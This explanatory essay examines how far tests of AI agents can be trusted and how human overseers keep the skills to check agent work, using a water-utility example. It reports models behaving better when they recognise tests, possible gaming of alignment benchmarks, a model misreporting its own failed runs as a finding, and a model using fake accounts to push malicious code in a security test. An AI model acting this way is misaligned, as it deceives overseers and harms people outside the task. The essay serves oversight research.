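The research group Epoch AI looked for the same gap in its own work. It gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements, and a person would still have to find and fix what fell short.

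In October, the two leading models averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those involving judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed this claim.

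In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Someone choosing between them by their record on questions with known answers would have had no reason to prefer either. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them which result was best would not have helped.

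These are one organisation's tasks and standards. The score also understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because the selection leaves out some tasks that AI can do. By October, Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. The score is still a reason for caution if an engineer has seen an agent do excellently on coding benchmarks and now wants its opinion on whether the dose limits suit the town.

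### When the system recognises a test

A system that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each, even if it isn't intelligent. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully controlled emissions only during those tests.

If an agent recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 30 of 300 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the work is real. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no upper bound. In practice, the engineer can't do this calculation because they don't know what share of the tests the agent recognises.

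Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and Anthropic looks for it with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong user cheema, 2026) summarises the results. An automated judge checks whether the model internally treats each test conversation as a test and whether it lets that shape a real choice. The judge found both in 43% of conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

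The figure does not show how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test. As cheema points out, Anthropic reported little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful, or it might treat the task as a game and take risks it would avoid in real work. Anthropic says it wants the model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and if it did, awareness would do no harm.

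Training can increase a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes alignment training that at least doubled this awareness. Over one long training run of a larger model, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one example, the model's output raised the possibility that the conversation was an evaluation that someone would check later.

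An engineer who wants to test an agent should make the trial look like ordinary work. They could keep the usual kind of request, files and deadline, and choose tasks whose answers they already know. They could also check a random sample of the agent's real work afterwards, since a system that can't distinguish the jobs people will check from the rest has less to gain from behaving well only in tests.

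### Selsam's argument

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (September 2026) that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if people could no longer control them.

The argument starts from the claim that training gives models goals that nobody intended, and that models often do extreme things to achieve them. A model able to overpower humanity would have many more ways to pursue such goals. To test whether a model would use them, researchers build "honeypots", staged situations in which it seems to have a chance to misbehave. But a capable model will have read about safety procedures, perhaps even the code it runs in, and will recognise the test. Developers will also train models to do better on measures of alignment, so scores will rise, as they do on every other benchmark,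 and models will seem more aligned whether or not they are.

If Selsam is right, misbehaviour in a test is still a warning, but good behaviour no longer counts for as much, because a misaligned model would also behave well. Selsam suspects that current models may already be as capable as models can get before good test results stop being trustworthy.

There is evidence for parts of this. Besides the rise in awareness, Cotra says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, led to a dispute on this point. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting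 incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models realised they were being evaluated. They disagree even though both had unusually good access to the models.

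The same incident also counts against the strongest form of Selsam's claim, because a test did reveal serious misbehaviour in a very capable model. Besides watching what a model does, researchers can use Anthropic's tools, which sometimes detect that a model believes it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. These tools could miss things too, but a model may find it harder to hide this belief than to behave well in a test.

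Tests can also predict behaviour in ordinary use. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites a June 2026 study in which OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to simulate a model's deployment before releasing it. The study's estimates of how often the model would behave in particular ways were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the estimate was 10 cases in 100,000 messages, for example, a typical true figure would be about 7 or 15. The lowest rate the method could estimate was about one case in 200,000 messages.

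This doesn't answer Selsam's main worry. In ordinary use, people can still switch a model off, and a simulation of ordinary use is weak evidence of how a model would act if it believed they couldn't. That situation may arise only once, and nobody can collect 300 trials of it. Selsam's argument is strong when applied to claims about how a very powerful system would act without human control, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore tests of ordinary work. The engineer mostly needs to know how often the agent writes faulty code under the utility's conditions, and can keep comparing its record with what happens at the plant.

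### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's own models was low. No test can confirm this directly, so Anthropic based its case on what it could observe.

Part of Anthropic's case is that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the second claim, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each of these requires generalizing from cases people have examined to cases they have not. Anthropic lists some ways this could fail, including that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes, and that abilities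 and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

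The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process.

METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how reassuring its agreement can be. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk has a 20% chance of being high, and that a reviewer reports "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low. If the reviewer also reports "low" 70% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" report reduces the chance of high risk only to about 16%. If the reviewer makes that mistake in 10% of high-risk cases instead, the same report reduces the chance to about 3%.

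A conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability also stops holding as models improve. By the middle of November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which the August report did not cover. The utility would face the same problem if its reason for accepting the dosing program was that the program could only recommend doses to an operator. That reason would no longer apply once someone connected the program to the pumps.

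## Keeping reviewers able to understand the work

Once the dosing program controls the pumps, the plant's operators will set doses by hand only in cases the program can't handle. They will get less practice, and those cases will be harder. Checking the program also takes skill, because somebody has to think of possible faults, judge an AI critic's objections and recognise a wrong dose.

### Bainbridge's ironies

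The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. But the skills needed to take over fade without use. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that oversight "degrades the overseer".

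Suppose an operator makes 20 dosing decisions a day, or about 7,300 a year, and 10 of the year's decisions are hard, for example because a flood has made the river muddy. If the program makes all the easy decisions, the operator will face each hard one after an average of five weeks without setting a dose.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the people overseeing automated plants at the time had learned the job by doing it manually, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. An organisation may therefore see no problem for years while its older engineers still catch the errors.

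People can lose a skill, fail to acquire one they need, or overestimate their skill. A rusty engineer may need only a refresher, while one who has never traced a fault needs proper training, and an overconfident one may not ask for either. The evidence is strongest for failure to acquire skills. Researchers can randomly assign people to learn something with or without AI and test them an hour later, whereas people may lose a skill only after months of work.

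### Skills that people never acquire

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

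The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. (The gap is given as 17% in the paper, but the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill reviewers most need. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the group without AI learned more because they had to resolve these errors themselves.

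How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
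| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who were already better programmers may have used it differently. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study, also says this comparison does not establish cause and effect. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so extra time alone doesn't seem to help.

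A chatbot also leaves people more to do than an agent does. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, cite a study of 54 students who built websites. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

Oertel and colleagues also tested how well people understand a particular piece of code, rather than how skilled they are. Each of 35 participants wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chatbot, without knowing that a test would follow. The researchers then inserted errors into both pieces and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. However, Oertel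 and colleagues cite another study, of 21 developers, that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

The best-known study of this kind provides weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, with 18 using ChatGPT, 18 using a search engine and 18 working without help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. To test whether the effects lasted, a final session had ChatGPT users write without it and unaided writers use it, but only 18 people took part.

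In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a study like the preprint they discuss would need about 159 people. They also found that the preprint reports one result from the final session in opposite directions on different pages. They argue that weaker connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and that quoting a sentence is a poor test of understanding. People find it harder to recite a sentence they didn't write, so the study adds little evidence on whether AI makes people worse reviewers.

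There is some evidence of longer-lasting effects. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily do for them, and they did worse on later supervised questions that tested what they remembered. Nobody randomly assigned these students to use AI, so other changes in those years may explain part of the result.

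### Skills that people lose

After using AI, people can do worse on their own even when they have not lost any skill. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, about half of them with AI at first. On the last three questions, when nobody had AI, those who had used it got 76% right and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions. People don't lose reading skills in a few minutes, so the AI group had probably become less willing to make an effort.

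The same uncertainty affects the main study of experienced professionals. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, doctors worked with or without AI depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the tool was introduced.

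The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). That would be about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

However, the patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, and patients in the later period were slightly younger. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but this adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences.

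The results of the examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% from before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the tool should have made up for at least some of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that it did, since 25.3% is higher than the 22.4% found without it. But the rate with AI could also be below the original 28.4% because fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

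A newer and larger study did not find a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using an AI tool, while using it and after giving it up. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

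| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

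The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, doctors may search less carefully when they expect help, and recover once they know none is coming. That would still be a problem at the water plant, because operators who rely on the program every day will have to take over without warning.

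AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Trainees can learn what to look for from a tool that marks polyps, but an agent that delivers a finished program may not show anyone how to find its faults.

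The medical evidence for lost skills is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one.

### Whether people notice

People who lose skills or never acquire them can compensate if they know about it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who had used AI noticed at least part of the problem. They rated their own learning lower than the other participants rated theirs, and some said afterwards that they had been lazy or had gaps in their understanding.

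But people who know they have learned less may still not know which of their judgements are wrong. In the experiment on silent defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were almost as confident in the solutions they got wrong as in those they got right. An engineer may admit to being out of practice and still feel sure about the code in front of them.

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about these effects and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it takes coding skills that may fade with heavy use. One employee cared more about being able to use AI safely for important tasks than about being able to code alone. Another said Claude had proposed something clever in a dangerous way, as a very talented junior engineer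 might, and that it took experience to recognise the problem.

The interviews also suggest how new staff might miss out on these skills. Employees used to learn how the system worked partly by reading documents and code that turned out to be irrelevant to the fault they were tracking down. Claude now often takes them straight to the fault. Several people said that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions, although one senior engineer thought juniors now got better answers and learned faster.

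Others were not worried. One said lost skills could come back if they were needed, and another was confident they could still write critical code very well. The survey can't show who is right, because nobody tested the employees' skills. The responses were not anonymous, and the people most interested in Claude may have been more likely to reply. The survey also dates from August 2025, when Claude needed considerably more help than it does now.

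### A minimum level of understanding

If overseers can lose the ability to oversee without noticing, an organisation needs a way to detect the loss. In *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose defining a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least that a person must understand for their oversight to be meaningful. The threshold depends on the job and doesn't require people to be able to do all the work by hand. A software engineer could forget the exact wording of commands, for example, but would still need to know what must always be true of the program and how it might fail.

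Lin and colleagues divide this understanding into the abilities to find errors in an output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when work should stop. They argue that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. An operator at the water plant might be excellent at spotting a wrong dose but unable to work out why the program ordered it, and so could not tell whether the next dose will be wrong too.

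One recommendation is to test people without AI, to find out whether they can still reason when the AI is unavailable or wrong. A utility, for example, could give an operator the record of a day when the dose doubled and 15 minutes to explain the change. It could also describe a failing sensor and ask when the operator would switch the program off.

Such tests can measure understanding, but deciding what score is enough is much harder, and Lin and colleagues do not give a number. To base a pass mark on evidence, researchers would have to follow many overseers and see which scores went with failures in real emergencies, which are rare. Until they have that evidence, any pass mark is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

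Short tests are also imprecise. Suppose the utility plants ten faults in a program and requires reviewers to find at least eight. A reviewer who finds 80% of such faults in the long run would fail about one time in three, and one who finds 60% would pass about one time in six. The utility could reduce both kinds of mistake by combining results from several years, but a reviewer's ability may change in that time.

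Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. This is plausible for a single emergency, which an operator either resolves in time or doesn't. But they support the claim with argument, and none of the experiments described here tested for a sudden collapse. A minimum standard can be useful even if ability declines gradually, as with eyesight tests for drivers.

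### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep people competent but tested few of them at work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) states that no study has traced which practices prevent the loss of understanding outside the classroom. The limited evidence comes from short experiments or from studies designed to measure something else.

Some evidence supports asking people to attempt a task before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think for themselves during a decision reduced their overreliance on AI. This finding is about the quality of a single decision and doesn't show that people keep their skills for longer. Lin and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which people first write down their aims, assumptions and constraints. This adds almost no work for the engineer, because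 a good review starts with a list of possible faults anyway.

Some of Anthropic's engineers do certain tasks without Claude to stay sharp. Nobody has tested whether this works, and the Polish study is a reason not to assume it does. The doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, yet their results in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the decline, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice may work better when people find out afterwards what they missed, which doctors usually don't. The utility could have operators set doses for a simulated flood once a month and then compare their choices with an expert's.

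Asking for explanations instead of solutions is the most promising habit in Shen and Tamkin's results. People who asked only about concepts took about two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But the groups had only seven and four people, who had chosen their own approach. A proper test would randomly assign people to each approach. The habit also depends on the explanations being true. A system trained for approval might give a clear and convincing explanation that is wrong, and a learner would have trouble noticing the error.

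Researchers often measure understanding by planting errors in work that people review, and Lin and colleagues propose doing this as a regular check on staff. Its value as training is less clear. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, feedback on earlier solutions may have helped people fix more silent defects, but ordinary practice may have helped too. Planted errors should resemble the ones the agent really makes, or reviewers will learn to find the wrong things. Someone also has to make sure that every planted error is removed before the program is used.

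It may also help to tell people that they will have to manage without the tool. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments, each with 172 people, in which participants could store information externally instead of remembering it. Doing so helped them work faster or better, but they then did worse on a surprise memory test. When participants knew about the test in advance, the harm almost disappeared, even if they had to use the external store. Shen and Tamkin's participants also knew that a quiz was coming, but the AI group still did worse. They had been told to work as fast as they could, so a warning may help only if people have time to act on it. The same may be true of audits that make staff explain AI-written work.

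### When people can safely drop a skill

People have given up many skills without much harm. Few adults do long division by hand, and most programmers no longer manage a computer's memory themselves. One engineer Anthropic interviewed said worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will someday go back to how it was before AI, which the engineer didn't expect.

A better agent can make up for a less skilled reviewer. In the earlier example of 100 programs, the engineer caught 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. If the engineer lost skill and caught only 4, the share of approved programs that were dangerous would rise from about 2% to about 6%. But if the agent improved until only 2 of its 100 programs were dangerous, the utility could approve them all unread and be no worse off than at the start.

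It is hard to know whether the agent has improved that much, because counting its dangerous defects requires someone with the skill in question to find them. By contrast, someone who has forgotten long division can still have good evidence that a calculator works. They can compare its result with another calculator's or multiply the answer back, and its designers did not train it on which answers people tend to accept.

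Even with calculators, people need to keep a rough sense of numbers. A person who types 800 instead of 80 will notice only if they have some idea of how large the answer should be. A more reliable calculator would not help, because the mistake is in the input.

Dropping a skill is therefore safest when another method can reveal the tool's mistakes before they do harm, and when people don't need the skill to learn something else that matters. At the water plant, programming syntax largely meets these conditions, because a program with a syntax error usually won't run. Knowledge of how chlorine behaves in cold water is less safe to lose, because the program can run without errors and still give the wrong dose, and an operator without that knowledge may not notice anything odd about the number.

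How much it matters that people keep their skills also depends on the agent's alignment. If the agent reliably says when it is unsure, people can keep fewer skills and call in a specialist for the cases it flags. If it has learned to give answers that only look right, or hides its mistakes, it will not flag the cases where people most need to step in. The utility can't be certain which kind of agent it has, so it should keep enough people who can find a dangerous dose without the agent's help, and train their successors before they retire.

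## Setting rules when output exceeds human attention

When agents produce work faster than even skilled reviewers can read it, an organisation has to decide which work a person must look at and what that person must do before the work is used. AI laboratories reached this point early because their own agents now write most of their code.

### The review bottleneck at AI laboratories

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. This figure counts only lines the company can trace to Claude, so the true share is probably higher. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

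As a result, human review became a new bottleneck. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three. Review now takes two of those three hours, so speeding up the writing further could save at most one more hour.

The number of changes to Anthropic's main codebase also rose, from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). Reading them all at ten minutes each would have taken about 52 full-time reviewers in May and 625 in September.

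The team that develops Claude Code no longer expects a person to read every change. Agents test each change and look for bugs and security flaws. A program then estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

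From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but the total number of bad changes may still have risen. If the team undid 5% of 1,000 changes before and 3% of 2,000 afterwards, the number of undone changes would have risen from 50 to 60. The share undone also excludes defects that nobody noticed.

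According to Wang, review is also meant to build a shared understanding of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

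These figures do not measure how well researchers understand the work. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, people may step in because they understand the code or only because the result looks wrong. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI writes that researchers are becoming less able and less willing to "take true ownership" of model-driven work, and admits to barely looking at raw code any more. This is one person's impression, but Selsam works at a leading laboratory.

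Other software companies report similar problems. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in this result.

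*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large software company. Reviewers there faced more and larger changes, and code authors who took too little responsibility for what they submitted. Developers who used AI to review code did not find it easier to keep up. AI review may still help, since the people with the most to review could be the most likely to use it.

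### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues measured human attention in 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Over the whole period, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted almost tripled.

In early 2024, human reviewers made about four comments per 1,000 lines. By June 2026, they made about 1.4 on changes with traces of AI use and 1.8 on other changes. The share of changes reviewed by someone other than the author stayed near 80% for changes with no trace of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappears when repositories are weighted by number of contributors instead of number of changes. Among 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the share fell from about half to below 30%.

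Reviewers may simply be writing about as many comments as before but spreading them over much more code. They may instead have less to say because the code has improved or AI tools have already raised the obvious points. The method also misses much AI use, so many of the "other" changes probably contain AI-written code. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer can fully understand a change without writing any.

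### Approval is not understanding

An organisation can require someone to understand a piece of work or only to approve it. Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person who understands nothing about the work can satisfy a rule that requires only approval.

Suppose the water utility requires an engineer to approve every change to the dosing program. The agent proposes 40 changes a week, each with a short summary and an "Approve" button. An engineer who spends ten seconds on each change complies with the rule as fully as one who spends two hours. Either way, the week's records show 40 changes and 40 approvals, and they identify who approved any change that later makes people ill.

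Approval rules can also distort the agent's work. Lumbroso argues that when approval counts as success, an agent will check its work against what its supervisor tends to accept rather than against the task. Approval training has the same problem, and it gets worse when agents supervise other agents, because each layer can add its own errors about what the layer above wants.

Lumbroso doesn't object to quick approvals as such, since a one-word answer can follow careful thought. Lumbroso proposes recording the reason for each important choice and what would have changed it. For example, the agent might write that the alarm waits ten minutes because the temperature sensor sometimes pauses for eight, and that the wait would be only two minutes if the sensor never paused for more than one. A second engineer could then predict what the agent would do with a better sensor and test the prediction.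 This test might expose an invented reason, but it can't be run if no reason was recorded.

Most of Lumbroso's examples come from the author's own projects and have no comparison group, so they show that such records are possible but not that they improve decisions. Good records also don't guarantee that anyone reads them.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test the people instead of the records. Their comprehension audits are meant for leading AI laboratories and work as follows:

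1. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, learn how its systems work and follow its research.
2. They select a contribution, which means a substantial piece of work that a person or team is responsible for, such as a finished experiment or a new way of training a model. It may include hundreds of code changes. They choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or seems to have had little human attention.
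3. They study the contribution before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to catch up.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or to answer questions.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person on the team must be able to answer for each important aspect of the work.
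6. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the team has shown that it understands the work. The pause also covers internal use. It stays in force during an appeal unless the team fixes the problem first.

Repeated failures cost the responsible unit its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

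The audits do not demand the same depth everywhere, because nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team did the work |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour |

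In a fictional example from the paper, a team builds software that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says the software leaves out any run that stops early. When an auditor asks where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead gives unfinished runs the median score for whatever they did not complete. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though someone had reviewed every change and the code had passed its tests.

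The engineer at the water plant could fail in the same way. They might be able to explain why the program adds more chlorine in cold water, but be unable to tell an auditor what happens when the temperature sensor stops working or which line of code handles it.

In another fictional example, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test and reports only the second result. The engineer cannot justify leaving out the first result but can explain exactly what they did and what remains uncertain, so the team passes the audit. Because the audit tests whether people understand their work, a team can pass even if its work is wrong.

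### Would the audits work?

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are, as with the spot checks on the maintenance records. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

The audits can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but they catch few of the individual failures. Suppose a laboratory completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 250 of them would fail an audit. Seventeen random audits would find about four of those. The other 246 or so would go ahead unless the company treated the four as a sign of a wider problem.

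Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting introducing the auditors to its systems. That is roughly 52 combined hours per audit, about as long as the engineer would need to read the dosing program. The audits would cost a leading AI company little, probably far less than a delayed release.

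That burden also gives people a reason to cheat. They could memorise answers or secretly use AI during the meeting. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make this harder, and the proposal bars companies from punishing individuals for a failure. But managers would still want a pass when a major release depended on it. Outside auditors could be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or controls their access.

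The auditors may also use AI to prepare, as long as they understand the work themselves. If they and the team both learned about the code from the same agent, they might share a false belief about it and never discover it. Auditors should therefore ask the team to point to the code, as in the example of the unfinished runs.

A company would find it harder to adopt strict audits alone, because its rivals could keep releasing models while it paused. Bodkin and colleagues think a legal requirement for all leading laboratories would be the best protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither has promised to let them test what its staff understand.

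No laboratory has tried the audits yet, and even a pilot could be hard to interpret. If the auditors found no gaps, the staff might understand their work very well, or the questions might be too easy. A pilot could check this by including some people who had read only an agent's summary of the work, without telling the auditors who they were. If those people passed too, passing would be weak evidence that the staff understood their work.

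The audits also give little direct protection against deliberate deception. If an agent hid a flaw well, the team could explain everything else and still pass. The team would be more likely to notice something odd than people who never read the code, but the audits are better suited to detecting a gradual loss of understanding.

### A conference that asks for explanations

Academic conferences face a similar flood of work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and the conference publishes all submissions with their authors' names. Each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding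 them.

The limit stops one person from submitting dozens of papers but does not control the total. In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in recent years.

The videos test understanding, but much less strictly than an audit. An author can rehearse, start again after a mistake or read an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt with a question. In the example of the unfinished runs, the team's prepared explanation sounded fine, and the gap appeared only when the auditor asked to see the code.

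On the other hand, authors do most of the work of making a video, while 52-hour audits of all 1,665 papers would take more than 86,000 hours. Authors who publicly explain a result they do not understand also risk their reputations. A sensible compromise would be to require a video for every paper and question a random sample of authors live.

### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in the water supply. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

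- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that something is wrong;
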